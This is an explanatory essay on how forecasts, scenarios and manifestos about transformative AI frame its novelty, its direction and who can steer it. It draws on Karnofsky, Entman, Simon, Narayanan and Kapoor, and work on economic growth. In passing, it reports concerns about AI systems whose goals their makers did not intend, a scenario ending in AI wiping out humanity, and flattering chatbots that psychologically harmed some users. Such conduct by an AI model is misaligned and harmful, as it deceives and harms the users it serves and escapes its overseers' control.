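# How forecasts and narratives of transformative AI frame the novelty and direction of change

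## Transformative AI, and what it means to frame a forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. People have already written many forecasts with specific dates, imagined histories of the next decade, manifestos and newspaper stories about it. Most of these texts include a claim about how new the change will be, and most also include a claim about whether it will be good or bad. Writers often combine the two. For example, a writer may predict that AI will soon do the work of scientists and, in the same sentence, suggest without argument that readers should be glad or afraid.

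Communication researchers call this kind of selection and emphasis "framing." To recognize framing in a forecast, readers need to know what a writer commits to by calling AI "transformative," what kind of text they are reading, and which claims tend to appear together.

### What the term fixes and what it leaves open

Transformative AI is usually defined, roughly, as AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which Holden Karnofsky wrote while helping the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) decide which causes to fund. He began by asking what the most significant developments in history were, and whether anything in AI could compare. He thought of those two revolutions, both of which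 he believed had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

Karnofsky admitted that this leaves a lot of room for judgement, and he added a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
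- AI systems can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or earned more than half of all wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

The rough definition is about AI's effects and the jobs test is about its ability, so a company's AI could pass the test in a trial while most offices carried on as before. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he expected anything that met the detailed one to meet the rough one. A later note from Open Philanthropy adds that developments in AI might lock in an enormous impact by some date before that impact happens, much as the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but certain by 1810. "Transformative AI by 2036" can therefore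 mean at least three different things, and a careful forecaster has to pick one.

Neither definition requires the change to be good. A system for mass surveillance qualifies on the same terms as one that finds cures. Karnofsky discussed the risks in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that he expected the consequences of AI progress to be mostly positive, partly because economic and technological development had done so much good in the past. He also thought that misuse or a major accident could cause a global catastrophe. A reader can accept his definition without sharing his overall optimism.

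In practice, this separation is hard to maintain. Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, because it reminded them of talk about a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, the note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. The chart illustrates size, but it mostly tracks things that people want more of, and they went up, so it also gives readers a picture of improvement. A chart of carbon emissions would also have shown a huge jump in the industrial era, but it would have left a very different impression.

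The definition also does not require the change to be unprecedented. Karnofsky pointed out that two such transitions had already happened in about 10,000 years, and he thought it a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented. The theorist of history Zoltán Boldizsár Simon uses "unprecedented change" in a stronger sense, reserving it for the expected arrival of a new kind of subject. Karnofsky's definition allows for such an arrival but does not require it.

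Several neighbouring terms get mixed up with this one. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the point that the older vocabulary directs concern towards systems that are human-like or sufficiently general in what they can do. The main terms differ as follows:

- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is a level of ability: a machine that can perform any intellectual task that a human being can, whatever it then does to society.
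- **Superintelligence**, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field that matters.
- **An intelligence explosion** is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, at a growing pace.
- **The singularity** is a supposed point at which change becomes so fast or so deep that nobody on the near side can say much about the far side.

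AI could be transformative without being any of these. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that lacks many human abilities but can read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, and so speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. The singularity differs from the other terms because its definition includes a strong claim about novelty, so a writer who uses the word has already taken a position on how much the past can teach us.

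### Forecast, scenario, manifesto, narrative

Texts about transformative AI come in several kinds, and a reader should hold each to a different standard.

A *forecast* is a claim about the future that somebody can score, usually with a date and a probability. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes some of the most closely watched forecasts. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

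One outcome seldom refutes a probabilistic forecast. In 2016, Karnofsky forecast at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and neither its arrival nor its absence by then would prove him wrong. Scores become informative over many predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of events. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. Of the groups he compared, mostly just the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd scored forecasts of the pace of progress, but a claim such as "AI will be good for us" can't be scored until someone specifies who "us" is and what would count as good.

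A *scenario* is a detailed account of one way events could go, presented as possible or likely but not certain. AI 2027 is the best-known example. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes it as having two possible endpoints. It is a mistake to judge a scenario wrong because a detail fails to occur in the right month, or to treat a detail as more probable because it is vivid.

A *manifesto* declares what its author values and wants others to do. It may contain predictions, but its author is mainly trying to recruit supporters. Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is the obvious example.

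A *narrative* is a story that links the present, a turning point and an outcome, and gives the actors roles. It can span more than one text. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) traces the story of an imminent revolution of thinking machines, often told with an apocalyptic undertone, through seventy years of AI research. Rehak argues that such stories shape which questions a society asks about the technology and which decisions look possible.

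News reports can turn a forecast into a narrative with very few words. In January 2026, the Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed its dates back, with superintelligence now expected in 2034, and described this as the revision of a "doom timeline". The group's earlier scenario did include an ending in which AI wipes out humanity. But by the newspaper's own account, the revised model gave dates for AI abilities and none for AI domination. The article therefore presented a delay in expected abilities as a change to the forecast of humanity's end.

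Many texts mix forecasts with other kinds of writing. The November post from Lifland and colleagues, for example, contains forecasts, an account of how their model went wrong, and a call for action. A reader can find the forecasts sound and still disagree with the call for action.

### Entman's four parts of a frame

The standard account of framing comes from the political scientist Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993). In his account, a writer frames a subject by selecting some of its features and making them salient, so that readers are more likely to notice them, find meaning in them and remember them. This promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement, a remedy, or some combination of these. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Journalists treated certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, blamed communist rebels for them,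 condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

A frame need not have all four parts, and what a writer leaves out can matter as much as what the writer includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people. Some chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, and 72 per cent took the certain option. Others were offered the same programmes described in terms of deaths, as a choice between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and only 22 per cent took the certain option.

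Frames do not affect every reader, and Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anybody, since readers bring their own ideas. AI forecasts also differ from the disease problem, where simple arithmetic shows that the two descriptions are equivalent. When one writer connects an AI system to new medicines and another connects it to new weapons, they are describing different consequences, and each consequence needs its own evidence.

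Entman's scheme fits short statements about AI quite well. Directly after their headline forecast, Lifland and colleagues add a paragraph on what should follow from it. Sorted into his four parts, it comes out like this:

| Part of the frame | What the paragraph contains |
|---|---|
| Problem | A company may soon have an automated researcher whose goals its makers did not intend, and may use it to build still more capable AI |
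| Cause | Companies are not on track to align such a system, that is, to make its goals match their intentions; China could probably steal the training recipe |
| Judgement | The result would be "an extremely bad position" |
| Remedy | An industry-wide pause, ideally, and then an international agreement |

The paragraph contains all four parts in three sentences. It leaves out what an automated researcher might do for medicine, and what would be lost in a pause and who would lose it. A case for pausing may well survive those additions, but a reader who accepts the forecast and the advice together never gets to weigh them. Someone could correctly forecast what AI will be able to do by a certain year and still be wrong about the other things the advice depends on: how hard alignment is, how well companies protect their secrets and whether an agreement would hold.

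### Novelty, direction and steering

Entman's parts are general enough for any news story. Forecasts of transformative AI tend to bundle three more specific claims.

*Novelty* is how far the change departs from what the past can help predict. It affects what evidence a writer can use. The history of factories can support an argument that AI is another industrial revolution, but it is mostly no help to someone who calls AI the end of human history.

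*Direction* is whether the change makes things better or worse, for whom, and by what standard. A claim about direction has little content without the last two.

*Steering* refers to who, if anyone, can alter the course. Writers often settle this by their choice of grammatical subject. When "AI" is the subject of every verb, the account leaves out the companies that build the systems and the governments that could regulate them. Rehak objects to saying that AI systems "act" or "decide" because it draws attention away from the organisations that develop and deploy them. He also claims that these systems have no agency in any meaningful sense. That is much more contested, but his point about responsibility does not depend on it.

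Two invented forecasts show how loosely the claims hang together:

- *By 2032 AI will do every job that people now do at a screen, and will free office workers from their desks.*
- *By 2032 AI will do every job that people now do at a screen, and will rob office workers of their living.*

Both forecasters make the same capability claim in the same words, so both are wrong if AI cannot do those jobs by 2032, and its being able to do them would not yet favour either forecast. They also agree that the immediate effect is that office workers stop doing office work. They differ in an assumption that neither states, about who gets the income once the work is gone. "Free" might be fair if transfers are generous or ownership of the systems is widely shared, while "rob" is closer if the income goes to a few firms. Both could be true at once, with AI freeing a worker near retirement who has savings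 and robbing a twenty-five-year-old who has debts.

Both forecasts also leave out the decisions that would steer the change, such as whether employers dismiss workers and what parliaments tax, although these would largely determine which forecast came closer. A writer could also present either forecast as familiar or unprecedented without changing its capability claim, by ending the sentence with "as the power loom did for weavers" or "as nothing in history has done".

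Actual forecasts can likewise differ on timing without differing on direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. But he is no more optimistic about direction, and had not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that year. On steering, Lifland and colleagues make their date conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. Quoting "2027" without that condition turns a warning about what happens if nobody acts into a prediction that nobody will act.

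METR, an independent nonprofit that studies AI capabilities and risks, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic had reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. On 5 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times, with perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up due to AI, and notes that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts sharply forward in response, while other forecasters still placed general AI decades away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for a voluntary slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*,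 OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, but Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it.

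## Novelty: unprecedented change or another technological revolution

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which is consistent with two narratives about AI. In one, engineers are using a good tool to make the next one, as toolmakers have always done. In the other, the tool is becoming a researcher itself, and may then become a kind of being that nobody can understand by studying earlier inventions.

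### Humanity as the subject of history

Simon's work on "unprecedented change" gives the fullest account of the second story. Simon (2018) starts *History Begins in the Future* with what an idea of history requires. To say that something has a history is to say that it changes over time, and people can only think of human affairs as changing if they can picture a future unlike the present. Ideas of history and change and a picture of the future therefore depend on one another, and anyone who revises one ends up revising the others.

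Enlightenment philosophers developed the version of history most readers know. Its single subject is humanity, which develops through stages while remaining itself, and whose future fulfils a potential it always had. Kant expected humankind to reach maturity. Condorcet divided history into ten epochs, and the tenth, the future progress of mankind, gives the earlier nine their purpose. The historian Reinhart Koselleck called this idea of history a *collective singular*. He argued that between about 1750 and 1850, the many separate histories of particular things merged into one "history", a word that now covered both the course of events and the writing about it.

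A campaign for women's suffrage fits this pattern well. The story is about women throughout, and only their condition changes when they gain the vote.

People who predict a greater-than-human intelligence describe it as a new being that would not grow out of humanity as an adult grows out of a child, and that might outperform, replace or even erase the people who made it. In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, Simon calls this a change *of* the subject, unlike suffrage, which changed a subject's condition. He considers the change unprecedented because the new being has no earlier state from which it could have developed.

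This raises the question of what such an event would interrupt. He answers that it would interrupt the career of an earlier subject, which itself arrived through an earlier break. History then becomes a series of subjects, each replacing the last, which he calls the *disrupted singular*. There is still a single course of events, but no subject lasts through all of it.

| | Developmental history | Disrupted singular |
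|---|---|---|
| The future | Fulfilment of a potential that was there from the start | Arrival of a subject with no past |
| Change | Stages in the life of one subject | One subject supersedes another |
| History as a whole | A single subject unfolding | A series of unprecedented changes |
| A typical case | Women's suffrage | The technological singularity |

For Simon, a change is unprecedented because of how people perceive it, not because of the change itself, and he says his argument holds whether or not anyone ever builds such a machine. Forecasters therefore can't cite him to support the claim that AI *will* be unprecedented. In a later interview, *How to Make Sense of the New Historical Condition?* (Marino, Tamm and Simon, 2023), he adds that writing about the singularity does not make him a believer in it.

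His evidence for the perception is suggestive but rather thin. He points to films such as *Her* and *Ex Machina*, to laboratory experiments with robots, and to the debate that followed Elon Musk's tweet about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. These examples show that the picture is familiar in Western countries, to which he limits his claim, but not how many people hold it or whether they still hold it when they vote or choose a pension. Simon (2019), in *The Transformation of Historical Time*, acknowledges that people now use both ways of thinking and often mix them.

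### Does finding a precedent tame the new?

Simon argues that historians are badly placed to notice what is happening. When they meet something new, they look for its origins, show that it already existed in a less developed form, and fit it into a long continuity. He calls this *domesticating* the new. When the public gets excited about robots, a historian writes about automata in antiquity or the Middle Ages. When scientists announced that humans had become a geological force, historians debated whether this began with the steam engine 250 years ago or with hunters 11,000 years ago. Simon thinks the longer dating is little use to delegates at a climate conference, who are there because they believe something new and urgent is under way.

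The charge is fair when people use precedent lazily. For example, someone might end a discussion of chatbots by saying that people once worried about pocket calculators too, without comparing the two technologies.

Simon's distrust of historical comparisons runs into trouble as a general rule, as he partly recognises. People can call something unprecedented only after searching the past and finding nothing like it, so the judgement depends on the comparisons he distrusts. He also concedes that nobody can conceive of something wholly unlike everything they know. He responds by treating unprecedented change as a kind of event that has happened before, even though each instance is new. But this also seems to domesticate the change, because it places it in a series from which people can draw lessons. By the 2023 interview, he was unsure that anyone could resolve the difficulty. He also warned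 that people who describe what lies beyond a singularity are no longer treating it as cut off from the past.

If unprecedentedness is a matter of perception, the perception may be wrong, and a historian who finds a precedent may be correcting a mistake. Today's AI systems have at least one obvious link to the past, since engineers trained them on a huge body of human writing. Simon asks whether historians should calm the talk of extinction and the enthusiasm for technology. He answers that critics who apply old categories before they understand a new concern do more harm than good, and that historians who always play down the public's worries will lose the public. His warning about haste is sensible. The risk of losing the public gives historians a motive to take the worry seriously, but it isn't evidence that the worry is justified.

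Precedents don't always calm people down, either. Karnofsky's two revolutions make AI look more momentous.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-developed case for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the label is not meant to understate AI's impact. They reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species, which they find in both hopeful and fearful writers.

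Yascha Mounk, interviewing Narayanan for Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), objected that anything on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. That is a fair objection to the word "normal", but Narayanan's main claim is that the transformation will take decades, not months or years, and that people have considerable collective say in how it goes.

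To explain why impressive AI may still bring slow change, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that headlines conflate. *Invention* is the basic scientific or engineering advance, *innovation* turns it into a useful product, and *diffusion* is the social process by which the product spreads. A review in Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, gives a legal example. Building a new language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan further divides diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and a later period of adaptation.

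Each stage has its own speed limit:

- *Invention* has to wait for the outside world whenever the problem lies there. Faster thinking can't produce ten years of patient records in a week.
- *Innovation* has to wait for reliability. A model that gets 95 per cent of cases right may do well on a test, but a firm that feeds it 1,000 invoices a day will get fifty wrong ones. Narayanan's slides stress that testing a model does not tell anyone whether the products built on it are useful.
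- *Diffusion* has to wait for people. Firms retrain staff, rewrite contracts and settle who is liable for mistakes, and in medicine or aviation they also need a regulator's approval.

The electrification of factories shows how long the last stage can take. Companies opened central power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories at the turn of the century, according to the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share took about two more decades to reach half. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. They made the large gains later, when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building around the flow of work.

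The argument that AI is a normal technology draws much of its strength from not depending on AI being bad at anything. A defender can accept every capability a forecaster predicts and still ask how AI will be adopted in hospitals, courts and payroll offices. Disappointing AI models are therefore weak evidence for the view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers who had adopted the view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might not have understood it.

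Critics object to the view of AI as "normal technology" for different reasons. Audrey Watters (2026), who writes about education and technology, rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* and treats "normal" as a rhetorical move, which makes it as much a frame as "unprecedented". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but rightly argues that this would not make AI continuous with past technologies. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) reports in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". His observation may be correct, but it tells us little about systems that do not exist yet. Diffusion may also be faster this time, since AI reaches people over connections and devices they already have, while a factory owner switching to electricity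 had to buy motors and sometimes a new building.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote to a large machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) holds that the framework is correct unless some discontinuity arrives. He names recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, as a possible cause and thinks people should take it seriously. He also expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, but he maintains his main claim that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. The titles in *At a glance*, the list of essays that Narayanan and Kapoor keep, show the same mixture of firmness and caution. One from June 2026 states that AI has not replaced software engineers "and won't", while another from August is about what AI agents "can't yet" do in open-ended AI research.

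The condition matters because the speed limits are weakest in AI research. An AI company invents the model, builds the product and is its own first customer, so it can skip most of the negotiation that slows a hospital down. METR's figure for Anthropic comes from this setting, so it is evidence that a tool can spread quickly inside the firm that made it, but it doesn't show how quickly the resulting models will change anything elsewhere.

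Some harms may also bypass the bottlenecks Narayanan describes. In the interview, he applies them to good and bad effects alike, but a fraudster can start using an AI system immediately, while a hospital has to adopt a diagnostic system before its patients benefit.

### What growth figures can settle

Economists can compare both stories on one scale by looking at total output over very long periods. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson of George Mason University found that rough estimates of world output over two million years fit a short sequence of growth modes, each with a fairly steady doubling time and far faster than the one before. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among foragers and about every 909 years among farmers. In the industrial mode it doubles about every 6.3 years, but Hanson treats the present as a mixture of farming and industry,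 so the world as a whole has not reached that pace.

Farming sped up growth roughly 250-fold, and industry sped it up by about another 140-fold. If a new mode of growth brought a similar jump, the world economy would double about every two weeks. Hanson described this as only weakly suggested by the data.

The significance of a doubling time is easy to miss, so the table shows how much the economy would grow at different speeds in the four years a parliament might take to turn a proposal into a law in force.

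| Doubling time | Growth per year | Size of the economy after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 909 years (farming) | 0.08% | 0.3% larger |
| 23 years (roughly today's world) | 3% | 13% larger |
| 6.3 years (Hanson's industrial mode) | 12% | 55% larger |
| 2.6 years | 30% | Nearly 3 times as large |
| 2 weeks | About 67 million-fold | 104 doublings |

At today's pace, the law would still suit the country it was written for after four years. At 30 per cent a year, the economy would be nearly three times the size it was when legislators debated the law, and would probably include many industries they hadn't discussed. The growth in the bottom row, a doubling every two weeks, couldn't last nearly that long, because 104 doublings would multiply output by a number with 32 digits. Each of Hanson's earlier growth modes multiplied output by a few hundred, which takes about eight doublings, so a mode this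 fast might end after four months.

The evidence for such a jump is thin. It comes mainly from two past transitions, and researchers infer most premodern output figures from guesses about population. Still, Hanson's search for precedents produced one of the most radical forecasts in the field, even though Simon criticizes such searches for making new things seem familiar.

Other researchers fit a single curve of accelerating growth. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did this in 1960 with two thousand years of population estimates. They calculated, partly in fun, that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. Their curve fitted the past well because for most of history more food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas produced more food. This cycle ended when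 richer families began having fewer children.

*Explosive-growth models* restore the feedback loop, with machines taking the place of children. Suppose, with invented figures, that machines can do every job and £100 worth of them produces £30 worth of goods a year. People invest a quarter of that, £7.50, in new machines, while £5 worth of old ones wear out, so the stock grows by 2.5 per cent. If research then doubles what each machine produces, output rises to £60 and investment to £15, while wear stays at £5, so the stock grows by 10 per cent. Doubling productivity has quadrupled the growth rate, and the extra machines can do more research. In today's economy this process stalls because there are soon too few workers to operate the additional machines. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson set the threshold for "explosive"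 growth at 30 per cent a year and judged that AI able to replace human workers could plausibly push world growth above it.

The usual reply is that some parts of the work will still be slow. Suppose a drug project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on work an AI can do and ten on waiting for cells to grow. An AI that works instantly cuts the project to ten days. This is a tenfold gain, but the remaining ten days don't depend on the AI's speed at those tasks. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe research by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues which finds that slow innovation in one industry similarly holds back others that depend on it. They also cite a 2020 finding that research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years. At that rate, a country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

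Sceptics can read the last figure as a sign that the easy discoveries are gone, while believers can read it as a sign that growth is short of researchers, which AI companies hope to mass-produce. But AI researchers who work faster will also use up the easier discoveries faster. Fisher and Severini reduce the possible outcomes to three. Growth stagnates if obstacles multiply faster than innovations, stays roughly steady if the two keep pace, and runs away if innovations multiply faster. Past growth doesn't show which of these would follow once machines did the research. A study like METR's is more relevant, though it covers one company and offers little evidence about the cells.

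### A disagreement about how to read the past

Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think this sort of impasse is typical. They divide people who argue about AI into *transformationalists*, who expect it to change society profoundly, and *sceptics*, who doubt that it can or will. Both camps have strong and weak members. A strong transformationalist such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil considers the outcome inevitable, while a weak one such as Bostrom considers it likely. Weak sceptics project different long-term trends, while strong sceptics refuse to project any. Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

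They argue that the disagreement comes from different answers to three questions: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far back and forward it makes sense to look, and whether technology tends to accelerate, progress slowly or stall. They conclude that the dispute is mostly philosophical, and that knowing how AI systems work won't resolve it.

Two examples show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of curve. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling rate of coal output, predicted that technological progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-shaped curve to early figures for internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, but it has since reached about 92 per cent in the United States. Kurzweil and Modis both accept that S-curves level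 off, and Kurzweil says they disagree only about when.

Surveys of experts can hide the same choices. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's extrapolations and relied on polls of researchers. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, which means many of them may already have held such views.

They overstate the burden on transformationalists, however. They say anyone who expects AGI soon must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI requires neither. A system that does the work of scientists meets it whether or not philosophers would call the system intelligent, and technological growth could level off after technology is advanced enough to remake the economy. Some of the dispute is also more open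 to evidence than they suggest, because researchers can measure how much AI speeds up a laboratory's work. Their conclusion is much stronger on whether faster laboratories would lead to a different civilisation, because on that question people on both sides do rely on the historical episodes they find most telling.

Fisher and Severini also note that believing AGI is inevitable can help make it so. The belief gives companies and governments a strong reason to build AGI before their rivals do. A forecast that presents unprecedented change as inevitable may therefore encourage the race that would bring it about.

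### What novelty does to claims of benefit and harm

An author who forecasts something wholly new can't use historical precedents as evidence. Optimists can't cite vaccines and rising incomes, and pessimists can't cite the Neanderthals or peoples conquered by better-armed newcomers. Writers on both sides often dismiss an awkward comparison on the grounds that AI is like nothing before it, then make comparisons of their own.

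Simon observes that people often describe the same technological prospect in both highly hopeful and catastrophic terms. If he is right, the novelty of a change isn't enough for a reader to decide which description to believe.

Some arguments about the direction of change rest on a mechanism and don't need a historical parallel. One is that people can't correct a system whose workings they can't check, and another is that cheaper research will produce more cures. Both still need evidence that the mechanism will operate as described. Uncertainty about the outcome doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, and it can be a reason to act, as when engineers keep lorries off a bridge because they don't know whether it will hold.

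Forecasts that AI will resemble past technologies have more history to draw on, but they can still be badly wrong about its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that powerful technologies from the car to social media had social effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. In September 2025 they wrote that AI companions, and the psychological harm that flattering chatbots did to some users, had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised. These examples cover only a few years and systems that people could already use.

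## Progress by default: does new technology improve human life?

Many forecasters who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies treat history as grounds for optimism. They argue that people feared the power loom, the railway and the computer, but life got better anyway, so AI will probably turn out well too. This argument assumes *progress by default*, the claim that new technology improves human life unless something specific prevents it. Testing that claim requires separating an improvement in a technique from an improvement in somebody's life, because the word "progress" often covers both.

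### Better tools and better lives

A loom that weaves twice as much cloth per hour is a technical improvement, and anyone can check that with a ruler and a clock. Whether the loom also brings progress depends on whose life gets better, over what period and by what standard. A mill owner, a shopper, a hand-weaver and the weaver's grandchildren could each give a different answer.

The philosopher Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795; last part translated by Keith Michael Baker, 2004) is the classic account of technical and human improvement advancing together. It divides history into ten epochs, the last of which is the future. Condorcet reasons that wise people base their conduct on past experience, so a philosopher may project humanity's future from its history, with no more certainty than the observations allow. He hopes for a real betterment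 of human beings, an end to inequality between nations, and growing equality within each nation, though machines alone could not bring about that equality.

In an older translation, *Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, Condorcet writes of "improvement in industry and happiness" as if the two advanced together. Yet he uses the phrase while asking whether a growing population might one day outrun its food supply, a worry that Thomas Malthus soon made famous. Condorcet answered that people would by then be enlightened enough to have fewer children, so even his optimism relied on people becoming wiser as well as better equipped.

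In *Technology* (2010), the American historian Leo Marx writes that Condorcet, Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson admired inventions as a means to progress, which they measured by how far people had freed themselves from kings, aristocrats and churches and built just societies based on consent. Franklin refused a patent on his stove because he thought that people who benefit from others' inventions should be glad to share their own. Marx's 1987 essay *Does Improved Technology Mean Progress?* covers this history in less detail and argues that people later forgot what the machines were for.

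By 1847 the emphasis had shifted to the technology itself. Senator Daniel Webster, opening a section of railway in New Hampshire that year, called the age "altogether new" and almost miraculous, and treated the railway as proof of progress. He took the novelty of the age as evidence that it was changing for the better. Leo Marx points out that Webster's most influential constituents were factory owners, merchants and financiers, who believed the new machines would eventually make everyone prosperous. Henry Thoreau, then living beside Walden Pond, called such inventions "improved means to an unimproved end". Marx argued in 1987 that better technology can certainly mean progress, provided that people can say what they want to progress towards.

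He also thinks the word "technology" encourages the confusion. Americans did not use it for machines and industrial methods in general until about 1900, and it became popular only in the 1930s. Once people had the word, they could speak of a mixture of devices, companies and laws as a single thing that changes society by itself.

In *Précis* (2025), a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, the German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi accepts that penicillin and the washing machine were advances, but points out that discovering penicillin did not guarantee anybody access to it. She also rejects the idea that technical and social change are independent. For example, falling child mortality helped make middle-class family life more intimate, and the printing press made a reading public possible.

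Jaeggi defines progress as a process in which a society solves problems and learns from doing so, and regression as a process in which something blocks that learning. In her view, a person who woke up one morning able to fly would have gained an ability without making progress at flying, because they would have learned nothing. She doesn't measure progress by the distance to a goal, since societies rarely have one, just as the inventor of the wheel wasn't trying to build a racing car. When a drought leaves a farming society hungry, she calls the food shortage a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no grain stores, it has a second-order problem, because its institutions can't respond to what it already knows. For Jaeggi, progress happens when a society overcomes second-order problems.

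By her standard, an AI system that ended a famine would have solved the first-order problem, but the society might not have made progress. The society might have built grain stores, or it might have stopped trying to understand its own food supply.

A weakness of Jaeggi's account is that somebody has to decide what counts as a problem. In 1810 the power loom solved a mill owner's problem, the cost of hand-weavers, but for the weavers the loom itself was the problem. To call a solution learning or a blockage, a reader needs a view from outside the process about whose interests matter and how much. Her account is therefore more useful for spotting an omission in claims about progress than for replacing the questions of who gains and by what standard.

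### The default argument

Few people spell out the case for progress by default, but it can be put in four steps:

1. Past major technologies raised human welfare overall.
2. They did so through mechanisms that operate without special effort.
3. Those mechanisms will operate for transformative AI.
4. So transformative AI will be good unless something specific prevents it.

The argument that new technology improves life by default usually relies on familiar economic mechanisms. People buy a new product only if they expect it to help them. Competing firms pass savings on to customers through lower prices. When a machine lets each worker produce more, firms compete to hire workers and wages rise. If all this happens by itself, an optimist needs no detailed plan for making AI go well. Karnofsky's qualified optimism in 2016 rested partly on a cautious form of this argument. Some optimists don't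 need it because, as the philosopher John Danaher has argued, they expect a good outcome only if people work for one.

The word "unless" in the conclusion lets a defender explain away any bad outcome by naming an obstacle afterwards, such as a foolish law or a greedy employer. The claim is meaningful only if improvement usually happens without particular effort. If every gain had needed a strike, a statute or a public works department, improvement would not be the default.

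### Two revolutions and their first generations

The agricultural and industrial revolutions, the yardsticks for transformative AI, both went badly for many of the people who lived through their early stages.

Skeletons give the best evidence about the first farmers. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to the hunter-gatherers before them, early farmers were about 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected, which suggests a worse diet or more disease in childhood. Their descendants took several thousand years to make up most of the difference. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, defects in tooth enamel, a sign of childhood malnutrition, increased by nearly 50 per cent after people began to rely on maize.

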